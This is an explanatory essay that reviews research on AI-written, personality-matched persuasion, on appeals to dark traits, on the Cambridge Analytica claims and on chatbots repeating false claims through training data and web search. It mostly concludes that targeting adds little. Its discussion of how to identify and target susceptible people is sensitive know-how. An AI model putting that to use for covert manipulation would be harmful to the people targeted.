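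Text models have also made guessing personality easier, though not much more accurate. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* explains that older programs had to be trained on a large collection of posts paired with questionnaire answers, while a text model can estimate someone's personality just by reading their posts. Peters and Matz (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, and found an average correlation of .29 between the models' estimates and people's questionnaire scores. That is about as good as the specially trained programs, but it accounts for only 8% of the variance. The estimates were more accurate for women and younger people on several traits.

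A conversation reveals more about someone's personality than their old Facebook posts do. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model chatted with people to assess their personality, and its scores correlated with those from a questionnaire at .38 to .58, depending on the trait. The model could ask a follow-up question when an answer was vague.

### Experiments in which matching helped

Matz and colleagues ran four studies, comprising seven sub-studies, with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, one for each end of a trait, given only a couple of adjectives such as "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants rated which advert in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. People one standard deviation higher in extraversion rated the extraverted advert 0.40 standard deviations higher relative to the introverted one. The figures for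 openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29.

Agreeableness made no reliable difference in this study or in the next two that tested it. This is a problem for anyone planning to appeal to dark traits, because low agreeableness is the only broad trait that narcissists, Machiavellians and psychopaths share.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people to see whether matching still works when people are told about it. They told some participants that an AI had written the adverts, and told others that it had also written them for particular personalities. The matching effects were smaller than in the first experiment (0.29 for extraversion and 0.16 for openness), but they did not differ detectably between the people who knew and the people who didn't. The informed participants learned only that the adverts suited different sorts of people. Being told that an advert had been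 chosen for them because of their own recent posts might have annoyed them more.

In later, stricter tests, each participant saw only one advert. People still rated a matching advert as more effective, but it did not reliably change what they said they would pay. The final study is the most informative because it compared matched adverts with generic ones. The researchers returned to 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, picked the trait on which each person was most unusual, and had ChatGPT write an advert to match it. People who saw a matched advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, matched adverts made no significant difference to ratings or to what people said they would pay.

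Across all the studies, 20 of the 33 effects were statistically significant and 30 were in the expected direction. So the effect is real, at least for adverts for phones and holidays. But no one in these studies spent any money, and people can easily overstate what they would pay for a hypothetical purchase, such as a trip to Rome.

Simchon and colleagues, who proposed the "manipulation machine", tested whether political adverts are more persuasive when they match the reader's personality. In their first two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real political adverts from Facebook. A program had already scored each advert for how much it would appeal to people high in openness. The wider the gap between a participant's openness and an advert's score, the less persuasive the participant found the advert.

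The effect was smaller when text models rewrote the adverts for open or less open readers. Its size was 0.07 and 0.08 in the two studies of real adverts, which relied on ordinary variation among adverts written by people, compared with 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simchon and colleagues argue that even this effect could swing an election. In their simulation, closing the typical gap between a reader's personality and the one an advert appeals to would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if their ratings of the advert rose above the midpoint of a five-point scale. People can find an advert persuasive without changing their vote, so the figure is weak evidence about elections.

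The most widely reported result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 Americans each debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Participants argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these details than when they debated a person without them. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

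This shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat people, but comparing it with GPT-4 without the data is more useful. The paper originally reported that the data made a significant difference, with a P value of 0.04. (Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05.) Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fix a calculation error and give the right value as 0.07. Their best estimate is still that the data raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped, so the result is fairly weak evidence for personalisation, but it isn't evidence against it.

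### Experiments in which matching added little

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages, each about digital privacy, renewable energy, sanctions on China or support for NATO. Some messages used between one and nine true details about the recipient, drawn from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others used false details, so a young Democrat might get a message meant for an elderly Republican. A third kind was written for nobody in particular. The table shows how much each kind of message changed people's views on average, compared with no message.

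| What GPT-4 wrote the message from | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No facts about the reader | 6.20 |
| True facts about the reader | 4.83 |
| False facts about the reader | 3.12 |

The generic message was the most persuasive overall, but its lead over the correctly targeted message was not statistically significant. On sanctions and NATO, the lead was significant. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably make its messages more persuasive either, and nine facts worked no better than one.

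Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4's information about what particular groups believe may have been wrong. Or its messages may have suited the average Democrat but relied on a stereotype, which could put off the many Democrats who don't fit it. Consistent with the last explanation, people who got a correctly targeted message were slightly more likely to suspect that an AI had written it.

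Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on politics in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, with or without details of their background. Nearly every approach shifted people's views by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was about as persuasive as the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not a small one.

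Personalising a message probably makes it slightly more persuasive. In the study of 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in three ways: they gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, or had a second model pick the replies most likely to sway that person. Together these methods added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point. This is the most precise estimate available. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected an effect this small.

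### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a matched message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' figures, the correctly targeted message did 1.7 points better than the wrongly targeted one and 1.4 points worse than the generic one. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a researcher who had tested only the two targeted messages would have reported that targeting seemed to help. Simchon and colleagues compared adverts that suited a reader better with adverts that suited the reader worse, as did Matz and colleagues in all but their final study. A campaigner's alternative to a matched message, however, is a good general one.

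In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short appeals for cancer charities and could donate some or all of a real ten-cent bonus. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. Mismatched appeals reduced donations in the first study (658 people), and matched appeals increased them in the second (642 people). Oddly, neither study clearly found both effects. In both studies, GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more than those written by people.

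The studies also measure different things. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, whereas the studies that found little benefit measured opinions on the issue itself. Persuasiveness ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changed anyone's mind. Simchon and colleagues defend them by citing an analysis that found a correlation of .41 between these ratings and attitudes or intentions, but with a correlation of that size, people can still rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which still describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed, cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

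Psychologists and political scientists also disagree over which facts about people a fair test should use. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that it was no surprise Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, since they had used simple demographic facts, and that richer psychological information might have worked. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this objection puzzling, because party, race and age strongly influence political opinions and are the facts campaigns actually have. They agreed that other methods might still find a benefit.

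Teeny and Matz could still be right about personality, because nobody has run a test as large as Hackenburg and Margetts' that matched messages to the Big Five and measured changes in political opinion. But a campaigner who knows only voters' ages and parties can't use a method that needs a 30-question personality test.

The subject of the message also matters. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies in China with 618 people. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines for people high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Matching worked only for conscientiousness and the vaccine. When the researchers read the messages, they saw that GPT-4 had changed the argument as well as the tone. The smartwatch message for less open people covered health data, calls and payments. The one for open people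 called the watch a "timepiece of art" and said little about what it did, which open people also want to know.

In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same features in both versions, and matching effects then appeared in nearly every test. The third study extended this to five new subjects, including a music festival, donations after a disaster and bottled water, and matching worked in 16 of 18 tests. Those tests were not fully independent, because they came from six pairs of messages with three questions about each. A careless tailored message can therefore fail because it leaves out the best argument, which may help explain why GPT-4's targeted political messages sometimes did worse than its generic ones.

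Xu and colleagues also found that people share expectations, which they call topic stereotypes, about how to talk about a subject. Overall, participants tended to prefer a lively, sociable message about the music festival and a warm, caring one about disaster relief. These shared preferences were often stronger than the effect of matching.

Even when personality affects how people respond, matching can be useless if people share a strong enough preference for one message. On average, participants preferred the extraverted festival message by at least 0.65 standard deviations. The largest matching effect in that study, for any topic, was a gap of 0.68 between people in the high and low halves of a trait. Even if the gap for the festival was that large, introverts would on average be only about 0.34 below the overall mean, and would still prefer the extraverted message by about 0.3. Some introverts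 would prefer the quieter message, but organisers who knew only that someone was an introvert would still do better to send the extraverted one. Participants had no strong shared preference for bottled water, so the best wording there could well differ from person to person.

Elsewhere, too, matching works best when a message is mostly tone and the product can appeal to different people for different reasons, as a weekend in Rome can. The political experiments asked people to accept an argument about sanctions or immigration, and most people seem to find the same arguments convincing. An average over 707 issues could also hide a few on which tailoring helps a lot. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which demographic targeting gave a clear advantage on only some issues. But a campaigner would have to identify those issues by testing messages on a sample of voters, which is also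 how to find the best generic message.

### What wrong guesses cost

In almost all the experiments, the model received accurate information about participants' personalities because they had filled in a questionnaire. A covert campaigner has to guess people's personalities, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

Suppose that a right match adds d points to the effect of a neutral message, that a wrong match takes away d points, and that the campaigner guesses the trait correctly with probability p. The right guesses contribute p × d on average and the wrong ones cost (1 − p) × d. The difference between them is the net gain:

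(2p − 1) × d

If p is 0.65 and d is 2, correct guesses about personality add 1.3 points and wrong ones subtract 0.7, for a net gain of 0.6. That is 30% of the 2 points the campaigner would gain if every guess were right. If he guessed right only half the time, the gains and losses would cancel out.

The correlations from the research on guessing suggest rough values for p. If guesses and true scores are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r, a guess puts a person in the correct half of the population with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The table applies this formula to the correlations above and keeps d at 2, which is an invented figure.

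| How the campaigner guesses | Correlation with questionnaire | Chance of guessing the right half | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Has a model read Facebook posts | .29 | 59% | 0.4 |
| Has a model chat with the person, hardest trait to guess | .38 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Has a model chat with the person, easiest trait to guess | .58 | 70% | 0.8 |
| Knows the questionnaire score | 1 | 100% | 2.0 |

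Assuming that right and wrong matches have equal and opposite effects may overstate the benefit of matching. The first study by Caffier and colleagues found a penalty for wrong tailoring and no clear benefit from right tailoring. If a right match adds one point of persuasion and a wrong one subtracts three, the campaigner has to be right more than 75% of the time for matching to help overall. He could limit the harm by sending matched messages only to people he felt sure about and the generic one to everyone else, but then he would be matching for only a small part of his audience. Better guessing also won't help if even a correctly matched message does worse than a generic one, as on sanctions and NATO.

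A d of 2 also seems high for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points in conversations where the model had true information about the participants. If the same formula applied, a campaigner who guessed correctly 65% of the time would gain about 0.13 points. In the same study, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, which required no information about the participants.

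Extra wording costs almost nothing, but profiles and getting each version to the right person cost more. This weakens a possible defense of the cheap-text view, that even a tiny gain is worth having if it costs nothing. The company behind a popular chatbot could match its wording to users for very little, because it already has their conversations. But the 0.43-point gain also came from one-to-one chatbot conversations, so even that company would gain little from matching unless months of conversation turn out to be far more useful than a person's stated opinions and background.

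## Whether people with dark traits respond to appeals aimed at those traits

Matching a message to a reader's broad personality usually adds little to its effect, but dark traits could be an exception. They partly describe what people want, such as admiration or power over others, and a campaigner can promise these things. People high in dark traits are somewhat more likely than others to believe conspiracy theories, but experiments so far give only weak evidence that they are easier to persuade or that darker messages work better on them. They are also a small minority, and a campaigner who tries to identify them will mostly pick other people.

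### Cambridge Analytica and the dark triad

The best-known claims about targeting dark traits concern Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2018 its former research director, Christopher Wylie, revealed that the company had built psychological profiles of Americans using data from millions of Facebook accounts. He called the result a tool of psychological warfare.

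Emma Briant's *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence*, written for the UK Parliament that year, draws on her interview with Brittany Kaiser, the company's director of business development. Kaiser told her that the company's psychological research on Americans went beyond the Big Five and used several tests designed by a psychologist. Kaiser's examples sound fairly innocent, such as whether people got along well with children or saw themselves as leaders in their community. Briant adds that some of the tests analysed the dark triad, but the remarks she quotes from Kaiser about the tests don't mention it.

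Cambridge Analytica probably asked some Americans about dark traits, but there is much less evidence that it used the answers to write messages for them. Kaiser said that the survey results went into the company's data and that its models used some of them, but she found it hard to say which campaigns had used what. The chief executive, Alexander Nix, first claimed that the company had used personality targeting for Trump, but later denied it and said that only Ted Cruz's campaign and some foreign and commercial clients had received it. Nigel Oakes, who founded the parent company, dismissed the microtargeting, telling Briant that Trump's real strength was his willingness to say what people wanted to hear.

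The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years and reviewed more than 700 terabytes of data. *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled* (Clarke, 2020) reports that the company's internal emails showed it could not accurately predict people's personalities from the information it had. The commissioner told Parliament that its methods were mostly "well-recognised processes using commonly available technology". Her office also found no evidence that the company had misused data to influence the Brexit vote. Facebook was still fined £500,000 in the UK and $5 billion in the US for privacy violations.

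Many political scientists had doubted the company's claims from the start. Kris-Stella Trump, in *Four and a half reasons not to worry* (2018), points out that the Big Five explain only about 5% of the variation in people's political orientation, so they add little to what a campaign learns from knowing someone's party. She also describes a successful commercial test in which researchers matched adverts for beauty products to the personalities of more than 1.5 million people. The matched adverts led to about 100 more purchases than untargeted ones would have, or one for every 15,000 people. She expects targeting to be even harder in politics, because people identify more strongly with their party than with the beauty products they use. Felix Simon, who later co-wrote the case for the limited-reach view, told Clarke that the company's psychological targeting was "mainly branding".

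These objections make Cambridge Analytica poor evidence that appeals to dark traits work, because a company that couldn't tell who was extraverted couldn't have found out what persuades narcissists. They don't show that such appeals fail, since they are mostly about the Big Five.

### Believing and sharing false claims

People high in dark traits might be useful to a propagandist simply because they believe more false claims. In *The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,021 American adults about 39 conspiracy theories. Belief ranged from 5%, for the theory that Osama bin Laden is still alive, to 56%, for the theory that more than one person was behind the assassination of President Kennedy. Machiavellianism and psychopathy were each associated with belief in 92% of the theories, and narcissism with belief in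 87%. Being a Republican or a Democrat was associated with belief much less consistently.

The associations were weak, however. The best predictor was a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, which had an average correlation of .44 with belief in each theory. No other characteristic measured averaged more than .27, so a dark trait accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in belief in a typical theory (.27 squared). Many of the associations with psychological traits weakened further when the researchers controlled for the other characteristics, because people high in dark traits also tend to see conspiracies behind events in general.

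March and Springer (2019), in *Belief in conspiracy theories*, found a much closer connection among 230 people who answered an online advertisement. Belief in conspiracies correlated at .67 with Machiavellianism and .61 with primary psychopathy, which is marked by callousness and self-assurance. When the researchers analysed all the traits together with belief in magic and the supernatural, the standardised effects fell to .30 for Machiavellianism and .22 for primary psychopathy, and narcissism no longer had a detectable effect.

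Differences in measurement probably explain some of the gap between these studies. March and Springer added up answers to 15 general statements about conspiracies, and a total is less noisy than a single question about bin Laden. Their Machiavellianism questionnaire also includes statements of plain distrust, such as that anyone who completely trusts someone else is asking for trouble. A person who agrees with that will probably be suspicious of the government too, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. People who volunteer for unpaid surveys through social media are also an unusual group. The larger study, which matched its participants to the American population on age, sex, race, income and education, is the better guide to how strong the association is.

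Uscinski and colleagues asked people whether they shared political information online even though they believed it might be false. People who said they did also tended to believe more conspiracy theories, with the average correlation of .27 mentioned above. The researchers describe the habit as a possible product of dark traits. If they are right, some people who share false stories are closer to spreading disinformation than misinformation, and correcting their beliefs wouldn't necessarily stop them.

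These findings don't show that it helps to aim messages at people's dark traits. March and Springer suggest that Machiavellians may watch for manipulation by those in power because they tend to manipulate others themselves. If so, a false story about a government plot would appeal to them without promising status or revenge. Belief in other conspiracy theories is also a better predictor than any dark trait and is often visible in what people post, so a campaigner looking for likely believers would do better to look for that.

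### Whether they are easier to persuade

Narcissists tend to be overconfident in their opinions, and Machiavellians and psychopaths are poor at taking someone else's point of view. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) therefore predicted in *A Persuadable Type?* that all three traits would make people harder to persuade.

The researchers asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions on two issues, free trade and slowing the economy to fight climate change. Each person then read a counterargument to their own view, attributed to an unbiased expert report, and gave their opinion again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the counterargument and nearly half didn't move. Of those who moved, between a quarter and a third switched sides.

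Contrary to the prediction, narcissists changed their opinions more than other people did, though the effect was weaker for free trade. Among people whose opinions changed, those high in psychopathy were more likely to switch sides, but this appeared only when the researchers combined the two issues. Machiavellianism made no clear difference to either outcome. Nai and colleagues suggest that narcissists' underlying insecurity may explain why their opinions changed more.

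The study had no control group, so someone who answered a little carelessly and gave different answers five minutes apart would look easy to persuade. The researchers also left out the 8% to 9% of people who moved away from the counterargument. If narcissists were over-represented in that group too, they may just have less stable opinions. The study is a reason to doubt that dark traits make people resistant to persuasion, but it is weak evidence that these traits make people easy to persuade.

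The messages were also neutral in tone and offered the reader nothing. If narcissists are easier to persuade with an ordinary expert report, a campaigner has less reason to tailor a message to them.

### Darker messages and darker speakers

Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, tested whether a darker message, in this case a rude one, works better on people with dark traits. They gave 1,340 people in Switzerland an online discussion of a disputed issue, such as using transgender people's preferred pronouns. The rude and polite versions made the same argument, but the rude one began by insulting people who disagreed and the polite one began by expressing respect for them.

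On average, rude messages changed opinions as much as polite ones. Using rude rather than polite messages raised persuasion among people high in psychopathy by about 0.6 points relative to people low in it, on an opinion scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 1.3 points when the message went against the reader's own view. Machiavellians also seemed to respond better to rude messages that they disagreed with. Narcissism made no detectable difference. These results were exploratory, and none reached the usual standard of statistical significance, although two came very close (P values of 0.052 and 0.053).

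Before repeating the experiment with about 1,800 Americans, the researchers announced that they expected rudeness to work better on people with darker traits. This time the participants read tweets by an invented politician. Those higher in psychopathy were again more receptive to rudeness, but only in messages they disagreed with, and the evidence was weak (P = 0.096). If there were no real effect, about one test in ten would produce a result at least that strong by chance, and the study tested several traits on several kinds of message. The evidence for agreeableness was clearer, with disagreeable participants significantly more open to the rude tweets. Low agreeableness is the one broad trait that all three dark traits share.

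People with dark traits, particularly psychopathy, may respond to appeals aimed at those traits, but this is a weak basis for a campaign. In the American study, people with populist attitudes also responded significantly better to rudeness, and they are probably easier to identify than people high in psychopathy.

A rude message isn't quite a dark-trait appeal, since it doesn't offer the reader anything. A speaker with a dark personality isn't quite one either, though such a speaker might attract similar people. Nai, Maier and Vranić (2021), in *Personality Goes a Long Way (for Some)*, showed 1,971 Americans a magazine interview with an invented candidate for Congress. His personality differed between versions, partly through which fictional character he said he would like to be for a day. The Machiavellian candidate chose Frank Underwood, the scheming politician in *House of Cards*, and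 the agreeable one chose Forrest Gump.

People rated the candidate from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant warmer feelings. The versions with dark traits scored 26 points lower on average than the others. But the darker the participants' own personalities were, the less they minded. The researchers averaged each person's scores on the three dark traits, on a scale from 1 to 7, and estimated how the ratings changed with that average. Relative to an ordinary candidate, the rating of the dark candidate was approximately

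9.3 × (the participant's dark score) − 55

The table gives the ratings that their estimates imply.

| Participant's dark score | Ordinary candidate | Dark candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the minimum) | 67 | 21 | −46 |
| 3 (about average) | 68 | 41 | −27 |
| 5 | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| 5.9 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 7 (the maximum) | 71 | 81 | +10 |

Nai and colleagues conclude that dark voters like dark candidates, and that the general dislike of such candidates is completely reversed among them. The reversal holds only for people who score above 5.9 on dark traits, just over two standard deviations above the average, which would be about one person in 60 if the scores followed a bell curve. Most people with fairly dark personalities still preferred the ordinary candidate, though by a smaller margin than everyone else. The experiment also measured liking, not votes, and a real candidate would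 belong to a party, which would matter more to many voters than which television character he admired.

### Violent propaganda and Machiavellians

*The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* reports the experiment closest to real propaganda. Braddock, Schumann and colleagues (2022) measured the four dark tetrad traits in 268 Americans and told them about an invented extremist group that was fighting a neighbouring country. Some participants also read a story, told either plainly or in gory detail, in which a guard from that country kills an elderly woman. The researchers adapted the story from one on the website of the Palestinian militant group Hamas. They then measured participants' beliefs about the group's use of violence and about its enemies, their attitudes to the group and their willingness to support it.

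The researchers had predicted that all four traits would make the story more persuasive. The story had no detectable effect overall. Attitudes to the group averaged 4.38 out of 7 among people who read it and 4.41 among those who did not. Narcissism, psychopathy and sadism didn't change the story's effect on any of the four outcomes. Machiavellianism made it more persuasive on two of them, beliefs about violence and attitudes to the group. The gory version also had a stronger effect than the plain one on Machiavellians' beliefs about violence, but not on the other three outcomes.

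These results could easily be partly due to chance. With four traits and four outcomes, the researchers ran 16 tests of the story and another 16 of the gory detail. Three of the 32 came out positive at the usual threshold, and about one or two would be expected to even if the traits made no difference. All three concerned the same trait, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate for attitudes was compatible with an effect of almost zero.

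Machiavellians also viewed the group more favorably whether or not they had read the story. Across all participants, Machiavellianism correlated at .52 with willingness to support the group. Most of its appeal to Machiavellians seems to have come from its basic description, including its grievances and cross-border raids. An extremist group seeking Machiavellian recruits might gain more from finding them than from rewriting its stories.

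Braddock and colleagues propose that the story didn't appeal to narcissists because it asked them to care about a group and promised them no personal glory. Other research suggests that narcissists are keen to join groups mainly when they can lead them. If they are right, the study didn't really test an appeal to narcissism. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after their prediction had failed. The same reasoning could also excuse almost any failure, since one can always say that the message didn't offer quite the right thing.

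### Scams that appeal to dishonesty

Fraud is a more natural setting for appeals to low honesty, because some swindles invite the victim to take part in something slightly dishonest. According to an old saying, you can't cheat an honest man. If that were right, people low in honesty-humility would be the best targets.

Malve's (2020) master's thesis, *Dark Triad in Central Route to Persuasion*, tested a similar question. He measured dark traits and the HEXACO traits in 200 people, showed them a set of emails that included phishing messages (fraudulent emails meant to get people to hand over information or do what the sender wants), and asked how they would handle each one, with options such as replying, deleting the message or blocking the sender. He predicted that Machiavellians would respond to a chance of easy money at a gullible person's expense, people high in psychopathy to a hint of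 romance, and narcissists to an insult.

He confirmed none of these predictions. Having been scammed before was the best predictor of responding, and dark traits had little relation to responding. Among people who weren't repeat victims, those with higher honesty-humility seemed more likely to respond, the opposite of what the saying implies. Perhaps honest people expect honesty from others, though Malve's data can't show whether this is the reason.

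These results are also limited, because each prediction rested on a single email, 200 people is too few to detect a small effect, and people don't always know how they would react to a real message. But this is the only experiment here in which the messages made different offers to people with different dark traits, so it is the most direct test of whether people respond to appeals aimed at those traits, and its results did not support that idea.

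Scammers may not need to know anyone's personality. Malve notes that 98% to 99% of phishing emails are untargeted. A scammer can send the same crooked offer to a million people at almost no cost and wait to see who replies. It doesn't matter to the scammer if the offer disgusts everyone else, but a political campaign or a shop could lose votes or sales that way.

### Most of the people flagged would be the wrong ones

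A campaigner who also cares about other readers has to identify those with dark traits, which is hard when the traits are rare. Suppose that 5% of people score high on a dark trait, and that a program correctly classifies 70% of high scorers and 70% of everyone else (both figures are invented). Out of 10,000 people, the program flags 350 of the 500 high scorers and 2,850 of the others, so only about 11% of those flagged score high on the trait. This share is far lower than in the example of the status-seeking commuters because the trait is rarer.

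Better software would help, but it would have to be extremely good.

| Correct for both groups | High scorers flagged | Others flagged | High scorers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |
| 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

A campaigner could instead flag only the 5% of people with the highest predicted scores for dark traits. Suppose a model could predict these traits from Facebook posts as well as Peters and Matz found one could predict the Big Five, with a correlation of .29. If the predicted and true scores both followed bell curves, about 14% of the people flagged would have true scores in the top 5%. This would annoy far fewer people but miss 86% of the people the campaigner wanted to reach.

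Whether this matters depends on how the message affects people who receive it by mistake. At 70% accuracy, there are about eight of them for every real target. If the message puts them off, the sender's gain from each real target must be more than about eight times the loss from each mistaken recipient for the message to be worth sending. A status-based advert for bicycles might meet this condition, since most people don't mind an appeal to looking good, but an openly ruthless message probably wouldn't.

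The candidate experiment allows a rough estimate. If dark scores followed a bell curve, the top 5% of people would average about 5.8 out of 7 and would like the dark candidate almost as much as an ordinary one. The other 95% would rate him about 28 points lower than the ordinary candidate. If a campaign showed him only to the people its 70% accurate program had flagged, his rating would still be about 25 points lower on average, compared with 27 if it showed him to everybody. Profiling would therefore help very little, and the campaign would do better with an ordinary candidate.

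This calculation slightly understates the campaigner's chances, because dark traits are matters of degree. Some of the people flagged by mistake would fall just short of the top 5% and respond in much the same way as those in it. A campaigner could also use ordinary advertising instead of profiling, and put the message where suitable readers already gather, such as a forum for people who admire ruthless businessmen.

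### What a text model adds

Text models make it easy to write a version of an advert for every dark trait, and they can adopt a dark manner when asked, as Weber and colleagues found with GPT-4. But people could already write such appeals without much difficulty. A human copywriter can think of an advert that flatters vain people, and the political experiments above included rude tweets and a sinister candidate. The harder problems are that people with dark traits are rare and difficult to identify, and that nobody has shown convincingly what they respond to.

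If people feel about chatbots as they do about candidates, a chatbot that seemed Machiavellian would put off most of its users. A manipulator would therefore want a generally pleasant assistant that appeals to dark traits in only a few users.

A chatbot might be able to find receptive people through conversation, without needing a profile of them. It could mention status in passing and drop the subject if the user showed no interest, so a wrong guess would waste only one sentence. This is speculative. In the study of 76,977 British adults, giving models information about the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, although that study did not measure dark traits.

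An experiment using only harmless material could settle much of this. Researchers would measure dark traits and honesty-humility in a large group of people, then wait a few weeks so that the questions were no longer fresh in their minds. A text model would write two adverts for the same product, such as a bicycle light. One would be the best general advert it could produce, and the other would offer status or an advantage over other people. Both would mention the same features, because Xu and colleagues found that a model can spoil a tailored message by leaving out useful facts. The researchers would randomly assign the adverts to high and low scorers alike, then let everyone spend a small real bonus on the product or keep the money.

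Suppose the status advert's advantage over the general one is d standard deviations larger among high scorers than among low scorers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers need about 31/d² people in each of the four combinations of advert and group. For a difference of 0.2, which is small but worthwhile, that is about 780 people per combination, or roughly 3,100 in total. If "high" means the top 5%, they would have to screen about 31,000 people to find enough high scorers.

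A second stage could replace the questionnaire scores with a model's guesses based on participants' online writing, to test whether any advantage remains even when some of those guesses are wrong.

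## How one widely used model can itself spread false claims

Campaigners who want to reach vain or dishonest people mostly can't identify them. A popular chatbot already talks to these people, along with everyone else, and according to the dependence view, this makes it more dangerous than any campaign. Chatbots sometimes pass false claims to people who have never come across a fake account, mainly when a story is new or obscure. But recent tests also found that they correct most of the foreign propaganda people ask them about and fail less often than ordinary search results.

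### How many people and products share a model

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. That figure comes from OpenAI itself and counts only time spent in apps, so it leaves out the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

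Many people also use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, and this traffic came to more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, use the term homogenisation for the way many products come to depend on the same few models. Each product inherits the faults of its model. If a model has the wrong opening date for a bridge, a travel app and a homework helper built on it may both give that date. They won't always do so, since each company adds its own instructions and sources. A single correction to the model can also fix both products.

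### How a false claim gets into an answer

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from the text its developer trained it on. This is slow, because a page published today affects answers only after a developer has collected it and trained a new model, often months later. Web search can bring in false claims much faster. When a user asks about a recent event, the software runs a search, copies text from some of the pages it finds, and puts that text in front of the question before the model answers, so a page published this morning can change an answer this afternoon. The company that runs the chatbot also gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users normally can't see. Changing these instructions can affect every user at once.

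The best evidence on training text concerns governments that control their own press. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that this control already affects what models write. Commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom.

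This can happen even if governments produce the material only for their own citizens and never target the models, because developers collect it with the rest of the web. The effect is likely to be largest in languages that have little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media account for up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a mainly Muslim people in western China. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in Uyghur may therefore get a government's version of events.

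### The fake video about James Talarico

Web search let a false claim through during the 2026 US midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video, probably AI-generated, appeared on X. In it, a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the previous election.

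The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. So did AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, although the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. A video did contain such an accusation, but it was fake, and an accurate answer needed to say so.

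Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. New stories are especially likely to create one, since a lie takes minutes to post and reporters need time to check it. A correction came quickly in this case, but a chatbot that searched the web before it was published could not have found it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), dated 21 October, reports that the real Zyon Lewis, whom the video supposedly showed, said it was not him.

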